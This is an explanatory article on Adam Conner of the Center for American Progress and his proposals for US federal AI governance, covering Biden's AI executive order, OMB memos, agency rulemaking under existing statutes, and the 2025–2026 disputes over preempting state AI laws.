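# Adam Conner on federal AI policy and executive power

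## Conner's background and his 2023 plan for an executive order on AI

Adam Conner is vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress (CAP), a progressive think tank in Washington, D.C. Since 2023 he has written, alone and with colleagues, about how the US government should govern artificial intelligence (AI). Much of that work concerns what a president and federal agencies can do before Congress passes a law. His first detailed proposal on the subject, in April 2023, was a plan for an executive order by President Joe Biden. Biden signed an order on AI six months later. It included a good part of what Conner had asked for, often in a weaker form, and imposed requirements on AI companies that he had not proposed.

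Conner came to AI policy from the technology industry. According to the Center for American Progress Action Fund's *Adam Conner*, he founded Facebook's Washington office in 2007 and spent seven years on the company's privacy and public policy team. During that time he built Facebook's outreach to governments and campaigns and directed its election work. He was later vice president of Brigade, a civic-engagement platform, and then the first Washington employee of the workplace messaging company Slack. In spring 2018 he was a fellow at Harvard's Institute of Politics, where he led a study group on technology companies and elections. He has also worked for the House Rules Committee and John Kerry's 2004 presidential campaign.

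The Center for American Progress (CAP) then hired him as the first head of a new technology policy team. In an op-ed that CAP quoted in its announcement, he wrote that "after 2016 it was impossible to not reexamine the role technology had played" and that the federal government was falling further behind the industry every day. He extended the comparison with social media to AI in *CAP Report Calls on Biden to Issue Executive Order*, the press release for his April 2023 report, saying, "We cannot allow the Age of AI to be another age of self-regulation."

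### Executive orders and the Blueprint

An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies on how to run their operations, which of their powers to use, and what to deliver by which date. It cannot appropriate money or give an agency a power that Congress has not granted. An order on AI could therefore draw only on current laws and existing authorities, as Digiday noted when Biden signed his. Presidents have less control over independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Biden left them out of his order's definition of "agency" and only encouraged them to act. A later president can also revoke an order. Donald Trump revoked Biden's in January 2025 and told officials to review everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025).

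An executive order has the most control over the government's own conduct. Conner told Axios, for its story *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order*, that one of the "real powers" of an order was the government's freedom to choose how to live its values in its own use of AI. He also pointed to the government's influence on the market. The federal government is the country's largest employer and a very large buyer of technology, so its purchasing conditions can shape what companies build.

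For the content of those conditions Conner turned to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published in October 2022 after a year of consultation. It has five principles:

- Automated systems should be safe and effective.
- They should not discriminate.
- They should protect people's data and give them a say in its use.
- People should know when a system is in use and understand how it affects them.
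- People should be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a human who can fix problems.

The Blueprint stated that it did "not constitute binding guidance for the public or Federal agencies", so agencies could ignore its five principles. Alondra Nelson had led its development as acting director of OSTP. By April 2023 she was a distinguished senior fellow at CAP, and Conner thanked her in his report.

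### The April 2023 plan

In *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Conner (2023) asked Biden to issue an executive order on AI immediately, without waiting for the results of a public consultation on AI accountability that the Commerce Department had just opened. The new order would build on two that Trump had signed in 2019 and 2020, and direct the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to replace its 2020 memo on AI regulation.

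Conner wanted a White House Council on Artificial Intelligence to run the effort. The Domestic Policy Council, the National Economic Council and OSTP would co-chair it, coordinate the administration's work on AI, and draft legislation for Congress. A president can set up such a body without a new law, and Conner named Biden's Competition Council as a model.

The council's first job would be to receive agencies' plans for applying the Blueprint to their own use of AI. Every federal agency would have to submit a plan within 90 days and carry it out by 2024. These are the only firm deadlines in Conner's main recommendations. Agencies could build on the inventories of their AI uses that Trump's 2020 order already required them to publish.

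Conner's second proposed requirement was an assessment of every AI tool that agencies or their contractors deploy, with public summaries. The assessments would follow the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on finding and managing the risks of an AI system. To cover contractors, he relied on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets the president set policies that promote economy and efficiency in federal purchasing. The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which writes the government's purchasing rules, would issue the regulations on an expedited schedule.

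This was probably the most far-reaching proposal in the plan and the easiest to attack in court. Federal contractors employ about one in five US workers, according to *The White House*, a chapter of a June 2024 report by the Center for American Progress and the legal policy group Governing for Impact. Past presidents used the 1949 act to impose anti-discrimination rules and paid sick leave on contractors. But when Biden used it for a vaccine-or-test mandate and a $15 minimum wage, challengers won injunctions against both. *The White House* argues that the courts' reasoning would not extend to conditions on AI tools for managing workers. Conner's 2023 version covered *any* AI tool a contractor used, which would be harder to tie to economy and efficiency in purchasing.

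Two further recommendations concerned regulation of the private sector. Conner conceded that the government might have no general authority over AI tools, so he wanted each agency to check whether the businesses it already regulates were using AI in ways that affected its existing rules. He gave the example of nursing homes, which might use AI to spot health problems in residents or to set staffing levels. Residents would be less safe if the software set staffing too low, and there would be a civil rights problem if it missed illness more often in one racial group than in another. The responsible agency would examine whether such uses defeat the purpose of its current rules and, if so, address them in its next rulemaking. It would not need a law on AI because it already has authority over nursing homes.

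Conner's other recommendation was that Biden make a version of that check routine by amending Executive Order 12866, the 1993 order that governs White House review of regulations. An agency proposing a rule would have to give OMB an assessment of how the rule would or would not apply to AI tools, and include it in the final text, much as agencies already analyze effects on small businesses. For instance, if the health department proposed new civil rights protections for Medicare patients, it would have to explain whether those protections covered AI tools that providers use.

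The rest of the plan mostly called for studies and plans without deadlines. The new council would work with the secretaries of Labor, Commerce and the Treasury and the Council of Economic Advisers on a national plan to address job losses. It would also work with the Competition Council to examine the AI market, including the dependence of large language models on the leading cloud companies. The Commerce Department office that administers federal semiconductor subsidies would study ways to track the chips and computing clusters that train advanced models. The options Conner listed included export controls, security features built into chips, and licensing of chips and large clusters. He also asked security officials to assess catastrophic threats from AI.

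Conner again called for an executive order in a May column for the Center for American Progress (CAP), *White House Must Take More Action To Address AI Concerns* (2023). CAP itself repeated the call in August in *Priorities for a National AI Strategy* (2023).

### What Biden ordered

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The following comparison shows how Conner's main proposals match up with the order's full text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

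| Conner's proposal | Biden AI order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White House AI council with three co-chairs | White House AI Council under the deputy chief of staff for policy | Adopted |
| Blueprint binding on all agencies' own AI | OMB to set minimum practices for uses that affect rights or safety | Weakened |
| NIST assessment of every AI tool in agencies | NIST framework as one source for those minimum practices | Weakened |
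| Binding NIST assessments for contractors | Guidance on AI in contractors' hiring; work on contracts for buying AI | Left out |
| Survey of existing regulations by every agency | Separate tasks for health, housing, transportation and other fields | Weakened |
| AI analysis in every new regulation | No equivalent | Left out |
| National plan for job losses | Two reports, plus best practices for employers, within 180 days | Weakened |
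| Competition Council to examine the AI market | General instruction to agencies to promote competition; FTC encouraged to consider new rules | Weakened |
| Study of tracking chips and clusters | Duty on owners of large clusters to report them | Strengthened |

How Biden's order treated the Blueprint matters most, because Conner had built his plan around it. Biden gave OMB 150 days to write guidance with minimum practices drawn "where appropriate" from the Blueprint and the NIST framework. These practices included consulting the public, checking data quality, reducing discrimination, giving notice, monitoring systems in use, and offering human review of adverse decisions. This turned much of the Blueprint into obligations, but only for AI that affects people's rights or safety, and not for national security systems. The order reduced the right to opt out to human review and remedies after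 an adverse decision, although OMB restored an opt-out "where practicable" in memo M-24-10 in March 2024.

The gap was wider for contractors. The Labor Department had a year to publish guidance on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring, and OMB had to make contracts for buying AI consistent with its own guidance. In its 2024 chapter, the Center for American Progress (CAP) pointed out that neither measure was likely to reach the tools contractors use to manage staff after hiring. CAP also proposed again an AI assessment in regulatory review and binding rules for contractors, which is good evidence that it considered both unfinished.

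The order would have affected Conner's nursing home indirectly. Biden told the health department to create an AI task force within 90 days and gave it a year to write a strategic plan that might include regulation. The department also had to consider how to help providers that receive federal money comply with anti-discrimination law, and it had to set up a program for recording clinical errors caused by AI. The order did not require the department to revisit its rules on staffing or safety.

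### The two demands on companies

Most of the order gave instructions to officials. Two parts applied to private companies, and for these Biden had to use powers that Congress had already given the president.

The first was a reporting duty for developers of large models. Connecticut Public's *Biden plans to step up government oversight of AI* (2023) explained that it rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that expands presidential power over industry. The Commerce Department had 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's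 weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), how they protected them from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior.

Until Commerce set its own technical criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. Biden required developers only to provide information, not to get the government's approval before releasing a model.

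The second demand concerned cloud providers, which rent out computing power. Biden invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and an existing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. He directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US providers to report any foreign customer who used their services to train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to verify their foreign customers' identities, much as banks do, and keep records of names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. Conner's study of chips and clusters touched on the same problem, but he had not proposed customer checks.

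Critics concentrated on the legal basis of the first demand. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) that "there's not a national emergency" on AI, and he doubted that Congress had intended the Defense Production Act for this purpose. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) criticized the order more broadly for drawing on "the outer bounds" of existing statutory authority. The trade group NetChoice complained that red tape would keep new companies out of the market, though Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work* (2023) noted that Meta, Google and Amazon, all NetChoice members, also belonged to industry groups that welcomed the order. The legal objection is strong against the reporting duty but weak against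 the instructions on agencies' own use of AI, which were the core of Conner's plan.

By the administration's own count, agencies met their deadlines. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reports more than one hundred actions completed on schedule in the first year.

### CAP's reaction and the question of influence

Nelson spoke for the Center for American Progress (CAP) on the day of the signing, and Conner appears to have issued no statement of his own. In its release, CAP said the order included many of the principles it had called for since April. Nelson praised Biden for acting "within the full range of" his authority. She added that some important guardrails, including privacy protections, could come only from Congress.

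There is no evidence that Conner's report shaped the order, although CAP's wording suggests that it did. Several of his ideas were already circulating. Conner himself noted that a federal advisory committee had recommended that agencies use the NIST framework or something close to it. In July 2023, Representative Ted Lieu and two colleagues asked OMB to apply the framework across agencies and vendors, according to a round-up of reactions from the White House (2023). By May 4, within weeks of Conner's report, the administration had announced that OMB would issue guidance on federal use of AI.

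RAND, a research organization, is the outside group with a documented part in the drafting. Senator Ted Cruz, in a hostile letter on Senate Commerce Committee letterhead (2024), cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for the section that contains the two demands on companies. He did not mention CAP. CAP had a personal connection to the White House through Neera Tanden, who ran CAP when it hired Conner, served as Biden's domestic policy adviser and later returned to lead CAP, as The American Bazaar reported. That connection would have made it easier for CAP's ideas to be considered, but it does not show that anyone drafting the order used Conner's report.

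## How agencies can regulate AI under laws they already have

A president's AI policy can become binding in two ways. For the government's own AI, the president directs OMB to issue a memo, and agencies carry it out. To regulate private companies, an agency needs an existing federal law that covers the business in question. It proposes a rule under that law, takes public comments, and issues a final rule it can enforce. Conner and CAP made proposals for both. The rules for the government's own AI have survived a change of president far better than the effort to regulate companies.

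### OMB's memo on the government's own AI

Vice President Kamala Harris announced OMB memo M-24-10 on March 28, 2024. The White House presented it in its *Fact Sheet* (2024) as OMB's first government-wide policy on the risks of AI. Sorelle Friedler worked on both the memo and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, as Friedler and Selbst (2025) note in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*.

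The Office of Management and Budget's memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave every agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer. Each agency also had to list its uses of AI every year and publish the list, with exceptions for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

The strictest requirements applied when an AI system's output was a principal basis for a decision affecting people's rights or safety. For example, an agency that used AI to decide disability claims had to write an impact assessment by December 1, 2024, weighing the expected benefits against the risks. By the same date, it had to test the system in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team review the results. It also had to check whether the system worked less well for some demographic groups, tell claimants when the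 AI had led to a denial, and let them appeal to a human where practicable. An agency that missed the deadline had to stop using the system.

Agencies could delay or avoid the requirements. OMB could grant one extension of up to a year. The chief AI officer could also waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. The second ground for a waiver is broad, and the official who applied it was also responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

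Conner and five co-authors thought the approach in OMB's memo could balance AI's risks and benefits. Their June 2024 Center for American Progress chapter on the White House proposed extending similar safeguards to organizations that receive federal grants and loans. Agencies already consider an applicant's finances and past performance before awarding money, and under the proposal they would also consider the risks of its AI. This could affect many organizations, because government spending made up more than a quarter of the US economy in 2022. But an agency could impose only the conditions that the law authorizing each grant allows.

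### The search for existing powers

M-24-10 did not cover how agencies regulate AI in the private sector. In 2020, under Trump, OMB had told agencies to list the laws that let them do so, but only the Department of Health and Human Services answered in detail. The Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact set out to do some of the missing work themselves in *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*.

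The report has eight authors. Conner, Nicole Alvarez and Ben Olinsky came from CAP, four others came from Governing for Impact, and Todd Phillips taught law at Georgia State University. They searched statutes for powers that could apply to AI, consulted specialists and asked outside groups for comments. The five chapters cover the White House, the Labor Department, the Education Department, housing regulators and financial regulators. The health department has no chapter, although Conner had used nursing homes as his main example in 2023.

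The report offers more than 80 recommendations as options for further study and acknowledges that some "may not be worth pursuing".

Applying existing laws to AI had support in both parties. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, said in 2023 that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Senator Mike Rounds, the Republican who objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, was one of four senators who released a May 2024 paper that called for existing consumer protection and civil rights laws to apply to AI. People disagreed much more about what those laws allow an agency to demand.

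### A rule on pay software

Reed Shaw of Governing for Impact is the sole author of the chapter on workers. One of Shaw's proposals in *Department of Labor* rests on the Fair Labor Standards Act, which sets the federal minimum wage and overtime rules. The act makes employers keep records of "wages, hours, and other conditions and practices of employment" and send the Labor Department whatever reports it requires by regulation "as necessary or appropriate for the enforcement" of the act.

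The department already uses this power, for example, to make employers record workers' hourly rates. Shaw proposed a new rule for employers whose software sets pay or schedules. They would have to keep records showing how the software determined workers' wages, and report regularly to the department's Wage and Hour Division.

If a company's software credits an employee with 40 hours in a week and the company pays her $300, she appears to earn $7.50 an hour, just above the federal minimum of $7.25. But if the software counts only time at the keyboard, it might miss two hours of other work. Her real rate would then be about $7.14, below the minimum, and the company would owe her overtime for the two extra hours. The Labor Department warned employers about this kind of error in April 2024. Shaw's rule would let the company continue using its software but require it to keep records that an inspector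 could use to find the mistake.

The act protects employees but not independent contractors, so the rule would miss many of the drivers and couriers whose pay depends most on an algorithm. Shaw pointed out that the department already treated supervision by software as relevant to whether a company controls a worker, which can help the worker prove she is an employee. He suggested applying the same reasoning to companies that closely monitor the staff of their franchisees and subcontractors.

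An agency with the legal power to act may still not use it. In the early 2010s the department considered a rule that would have made employers explain to workers how their pay was calculated, but never proposed one.

### A rule on credit decisions

In *Financial Regulatory Agencies*, Phillips and Conner start their proposal on credit from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Under the act, a lender that turns down an applicant must give "a statement of reasons". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can issue regulations that are "necessary or proper" to achieve the act's purposes or prevent evasion.

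The CFPB had already applied this to AI in guidance that told lenders not to use an algorithm too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons for a denial. According to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence in Consumer Lending*, the CFPB's 2023 guidance required lenders to list the actual reason.

Phillips and Conner wanted the CFPB to go further and impose four duties on lenders that use AI:

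- Review the system periodically for discrimination and for whether the lender can still explain its decisions.
- Let CFPB examiners see the source code and how the lender obtained its data.
- Stop using credit scores or models from other companies if those companies built them with AI that nobody can explain.
- Employ people with AI expertise and make one official responsible, as agencies had to do under M-24-10.

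A bank that buys credit scores from an outside vendor may know only that a rejected applicant had a low score. Under these rules, the bank would have to find out how the vendor's model works, and stop using it if the vendor could not explain it. The vendor would then have to change its product or lose the sale, even though the CFPB would be regulating the bank.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as an explanation. Phillips and Conner wanted lenders' systems to be explainable to both experts and ordinary people. OMB had asked less of the government in M-24-10, which accepted that exact explanations of an AI decision "may not be technically feasible" and allowed agencies to describe the decision's general nature. A strict version of the lending rule could rule out models that are more accurate than the ones lenders would use instead, while a loose one might let a bank give a simple explanation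 that does not match what the model did.

### The end of judicial deference

Any company that objected to such a rule could sue, and the agency would have to persuade a court that a law written decades ago covers the company's software. For 40 years, the Chevron doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court decision, gave agencies an advantage in disputes over what a statute meant. A court that found a statute unclear had to accept the agency's interpretation if it was reasonable.

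The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on June 28, 2024, days after the report came out. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still find an agency's view persuasive.

However, the Court recognized that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion on purpose, for instance by letting it issue rules that are "appropriate". In those cases a court checks that the agency has stayed within its power and has good reasons for its decision.

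This helps some of the report's proposals much more than others. Shaw's rule on pay records looks fairly safe, because Congress told the Labor Department to decide which records and reports are "necessary or appropriate". The credit act's "necessary or proper" wording gives the CFPB similar room. A regular check for discrimination would be easier to defend on that basis than a requirement to hire AI specialists, which is further from anything in the act.

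Other ideas in Conner's chapter would be much harder to defend. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators, can place a "financial market utility" under Federal Reserve supervision. The law defines this as an operator of a system for transferring, clearing or settling payments or other financial transactions. Phillips and Conner suggested that the council consider using this power on major AI suppliers if the financial system came to depend on them. They conceded that these suppliers do not settle transactions, but argued that a failure of the suppliers' software could cause the same kind of crisis. That is a good reason for Congress to change the definition, but a court reading the current definition for itself may well find that it does not cover an AI company.

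The Center for American Progress report was written before the Supreme Court's ruling, but its authors expected the Court to limit or overturn Chevron. They argued that careful analysis of statutes would become more important than ever. They had not assessed how likely each proposal was to survive a lawsuit, though they called such an assessment "a necessary precursor to action". They also argued that learning the limits of current laws would help Congress see what new ones were needed.

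Under *Loper Bright*, courts also do not defer to a Trump agency that interprets a statute narrowly to avoid regulating AI.

### What survived Trump's return

When the report came out, Axios noted that agencies were already short of staff and money, and that a future Republican administration could undo whatever they did. Trump took office seven months later, which left little time for a new rule to go through proposal, public comment and final approval.

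Trump revoked the Biden AI order on his first day in office, but this did not by itself cancel what agencies had done under it, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025). Memo M-24-10 therefore remained in place until April, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). In a White House announcement (2025), federal technology official Greg Barbaccia blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI.

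Even so, the new memo kept much of the old one.

| Subject | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers | Required | Kept |
| Yearly public list of AI uses | Required | Kept |
| AI under minimum practices | AI that affects rights or safety | A single category of "high-impact" AI |
| Exempting a use that OMB presumes to be covered | Decision by the chief AI officer after a risk assessment, with a report to OMB | Decision by "an appropriate agency official", with written notice to the chief AI officer |
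| Testing and impact assessment | Required | Kept, except for limited pilots |
| Test for worse performance in some demographic groups | Required | No separate test; the assessment must address expected discrimination |
| Notice to people after an adverse decision | Required | Not among the minimum practices |
| Human review on appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Opting out of AI | Where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
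| Deadline for minimum practices | December 1, 2024 | One year after the memo |

Brookings found the continuity between the administrations more striking than the changes, which is true of the offices and procedures but less true for people whose benefits claims an AI system helps to reject. The minimum practices no longer require agencies to tell them that AI was involved, and agencies can more easily decide that a system doesn't need the safeguards at all. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* describes the new approach as "more flexible" and "agency-driven".

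Some of the continuity comes from laws that Trump could not revoke by executive order. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires agencies to publish plans for complying with OMB's guidance, and another law requires them to list their AI uses. The chief AI officers, however, came from Biden's order, and Trump's OMB chose to keep them.

The White House chapter of CAP's report recommended that OMB prevent agencies from becoming dependent on a single AI company. OMB's purchasing memos tried to do this under Biden later in 2024 and under Trump in April 2025. OMB had been working on the subject before the report came out, so the overlap is weak evidence of CAP's influence.

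The recommendation closest to a new rule for companies was also already under way. In the chapter *Housing Regulators*, Rodriguez urged agencies to finish a proposed rule on software that estimates home values for mortgages. She wanted the rule to set specific minimum standards and let customers ask for an appraisal without AI. Six agencies issued the final rule that summer. It requires lenders to have controls to ensure the software complies with anti-discrimination law, but largely lets lenders design those controls.

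CAP and Governing for Impact had looked for ways agencies could use their existing powers to regulate AI, but under Trump, policy on private companies moved in the opposite direction. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, directed OMB to work with agencies to find and then revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. The plan also called for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden. But it gave the council of chief AI officers a larger role in coordinating the government's own AI.

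Two federal actions have weakened the proposal on credit. In April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing bans on unintentional discrimination. The reviews that Phillips and Conner wanted would have checked for this kind of discrimination. The CFPB has also withdrawn its guidance on how lenders should explain credit denials, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Comment on HFSC Democrats RFI on AI Risks and Modernization* (2026). It could do so quickly because guidance does not require the long process that a formal rule does. Lenders that use AI must still give rejected applicants a statement of reasons, because that duty is in the act itself.

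## What Conner and CAP ask of Congress, and the dispute over state AI laws

Congress could settle by law much of what presidents and agencies have tried to handle with orders, memos and old statutes. But it rarely legislates on technology, and a law on AI might have to last for decades. Conner's 2023 proposals suit a Congress that may regulate AI only once. They combine broad principles, which regulators could apply to products that do not exist yet, with emergency powers for threats that may come later. Congress has not passed such a law. Since 2025, much of its debate about AI has been about whether to stop states from passing their own AI laws.

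### The law CAP asked for in 2023

In July 2023 Conner and Megan Shahi, CAP's director of technology policy, answered a White House request for ideas on a national AI strategy. CAP published a revised version of their letter in August. Shahi and Conner (2023) repeated the call for an executive order and added proposals for Congress.

They wanted Congress to write two of the five principles in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights into law. The principle that systems should be safe and effective could become a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. The other would become a ban on algorithmic discrimination. The law would also prohibit specific practices, and a designated regulator would write detailed rules for particular technologies or markets. That regulator could be a new agency or an existing one with more staff and powers. They also supported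 a separate federal privacy law.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The ban on discrimination would apply to it immediately, and the regulator could later require a particular test for hiring software. If employers switched to AI interviewers ten years later, the ban would still apply, and the regulator could write a new rule without going back to Congress.

The proposal's weak point is how much Congress would leave to the regulator. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Shahi and Conner knew this and asked for "specific and clear delegations of authority". But a law cannot be very specific about technology that does not yet exist. The more Congress relied on broad principles, the more easily companies could argue that it never authorized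 a particular rule.

Shahi and Conner wanted the riskiest uses of AI to require government approval before deployment. They also wanted Congress to ban some uses outright and update the law on who is liable when AI causes harm. They said the list of high-risk uses should go beyond national security and public safety to include systems that affect people's livelihoods, and pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which treats AI in hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. They did not draw up a list of their own.

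Shahi and Conner's boldest proposals were emergency powers. Congress might require "technical kill switches" in AI systems, or let the president temporarily remove a dangerous system from interstate commerce. The government had already struggled to act against foreign-owned TikTok, and they expected a dangerous system built by an American company to be even harder to act against. They cited the RESTRICT Act as a possible model, a bill under which the executive branch could act first and Congress and the courts would step in quickly. They did not say how long a removal could last or what evidence a president would need.

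By 2024 CAP was also pressing for narrower laws that Congress seemed more likely to pass. That May, Conner, Alondra Nelson and Ben Olinsky argued in a CAP article that Congress should act on privacy and children's safety to prove it could regulate technology at all. Two days later Rounds and three other senators released their AI roadmap. Patrick Gaspard, then CAP's president, responded in *Congress Must Go Beyond the AI Roadmap To Truly Protect Americans* by calling for a comprehensive privacy law, which he noted had support from both parties.

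### The jobs guarantee

*CAP Urges National AI Strategy to Address Jobs, National Security, Civil Rights*, the announcement of CAP's 2023 comments, led with jobs. The most ambitious idea was a job guarantee, a government commitment that workers displaced by AI would be able to find employment. Shahi and Conner did not say who would employ these workers, what they would earn or what the program would cost.

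Their other proposals for displaced workers built on existing programs. Congress could open unemployment insurance to more people and pay higher benefits for longer. It could also create a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helps people who lose their jobs to foreign competition, for people who lose theirs to technology. For workers at risk of losing their jobs, the Center for American Progress pointed to Austria in its comments, where employees can take two months to a year of paid leave for education.

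Shahi and Conner also wanted to influence the kinds of AI that companies build and buy. They suggested European-style limits on layoffs, stronger bargaining rights for unions, and a national laboratory to develop AI tools that help workers. A "general monopoly tax" would reduce the largest technology companies' control over AI, and tax credits would reward AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them.

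The tax credits would be hard to design. If software lets a call center agent handle twice as many calls, the company may need only half as many agents. Whether the software helps workers or replaces them depends partly on how many calls come in, which the tax authorities could not know when they granted the credit.

### Preemption and the 2025 moratorium

While Congress debated, states passed their own AI laws. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also preempt state law by barring states from regulating a subject at all.

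How much power states keep depends on how Congress writes the law. A federal law can set a floor that states may exceed, as the federal minimum wage does by letting states require employers to pay more. It can also set a ceiling, which prevents states from going beyond the federal standard. A moratorium stops states from enforcing their laws for a set period, even if no federal rules replace them.

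House Republicans' 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws regulating AI. The Senate tried tying a version of it to federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it from the bill. That margin overstates the opposition to preemption, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise on a shorter version collapsed.

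House Republican leaders considered trying again in November 2025, this time in the annual defense bill. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez 2025), written solely by CAP senior policy analyst Nicole Alvarez, set out CAP's case against both attempts. In a CAP press release, she objected that a moratorium would stop progress in the states "without offering any federal protections in return". She argued that states were responding to real problems and that blocking them would protect only the industry.

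Supporters of a single national rule point out that AI companies sell the same model in every state. If each state sets different requirements for testing or disclosure, a company must either build different versions or follow the strictest state everywhere. Following the strictest state lets its legislature make policy for people who cannot vote for it. A large developer can also afford lawyers in 50 states more easily than a small one can. Londono (2026) made a version of this case in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He called a patchwork of state rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wrote that a federal AI framework could benefit both consumers and industry only if it preempted state laws.

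This is a good argument for federal rules on how companies develop models. It does not justify the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. It is also weaker when applied to laws on how a local employer or landlord uses AI, since businesses already follow different state laws on employment and housing.

### Trump's order against state laws

Congress left preemption out of the defense bill, and on December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He had said the previous month that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. Because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, Trump used the order to have the Justice Department challenge state laws in court and his administration prepare a proposal for Congress. According to AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over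 AI Regulation*, the proposal was to be for a uniform federal framework that preempts state and local laws.

The first result came in Colorado, whose 2024 AI law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination when they used AI for important decisions such as hiring and lending. Shahi and Conner had wanted Congress to enact a similar duty of care and discrimination ban.

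Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on April 9, 2026. According to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, the Justice Department joined the case against Colorado two weeks later, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days after that, the court blocked enforcement completely. State lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement, which Jung expected the governor to sign.

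Andy Jung, a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, counts this as the first win for the department's AI task force. Colorado agreed to the pause before the court acted, so the win is weak evidence that the administration's legal arguments would succeed against a state that contested them. But the lawsuit had a large practical effect, since Colorado was soon rewriting its law.

CAP held an online discussion about preemption of state AI laws on April 29, days after the Colorado ruling. In its announcement, *Preemption of State AI Laws Is Not the Path Forward*, CAP complained that the administration and Congress were pursuing AI legislation "focused almost entirely" on preemption. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (2026), speakers warned that a national standard could become a ceiling instead of a baseline and weaken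 existing protections for workers and consumers.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the bill would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, set federal rules requiring audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year.

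The draft at least partly met Alvarez's objection to the 2025 moratorium, since states would lose power for a shorter time and the public would get audits. But House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, wrote the most useful criticism of the draft, because he wants a federal law on AI safety and called this the best federal framework for frontier AI safety that anyone had proposed. But he judged that its "sweeping preemption" of state laws would make it do more harm than good as written, and he urged Congress to fix it. He objected to how many state laws it would override, so a narrower preemption clause could answer his objection.

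Neither Conner nor CAP appears to have said directly whether they would accept preemption in exchange for strong federal rules, or to have published a response to the Obernolte-Trahan draft. The title of CAP's April event suggests it would refuse, but Alvarez's complaint about getting nothing in return suggests it might accept a deal. CAP has also supported preemption before. In 2023 Shahi and Conner named the American Data Privacy and Protection Act as the kind of privacy law they wanted, and that bill would have overridden many state privacy laws, with a list of exceptions. CAP's objection therefore seems to be more about the deals on offer than about preemption itself.

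### Waivers under the SANDBOX Act

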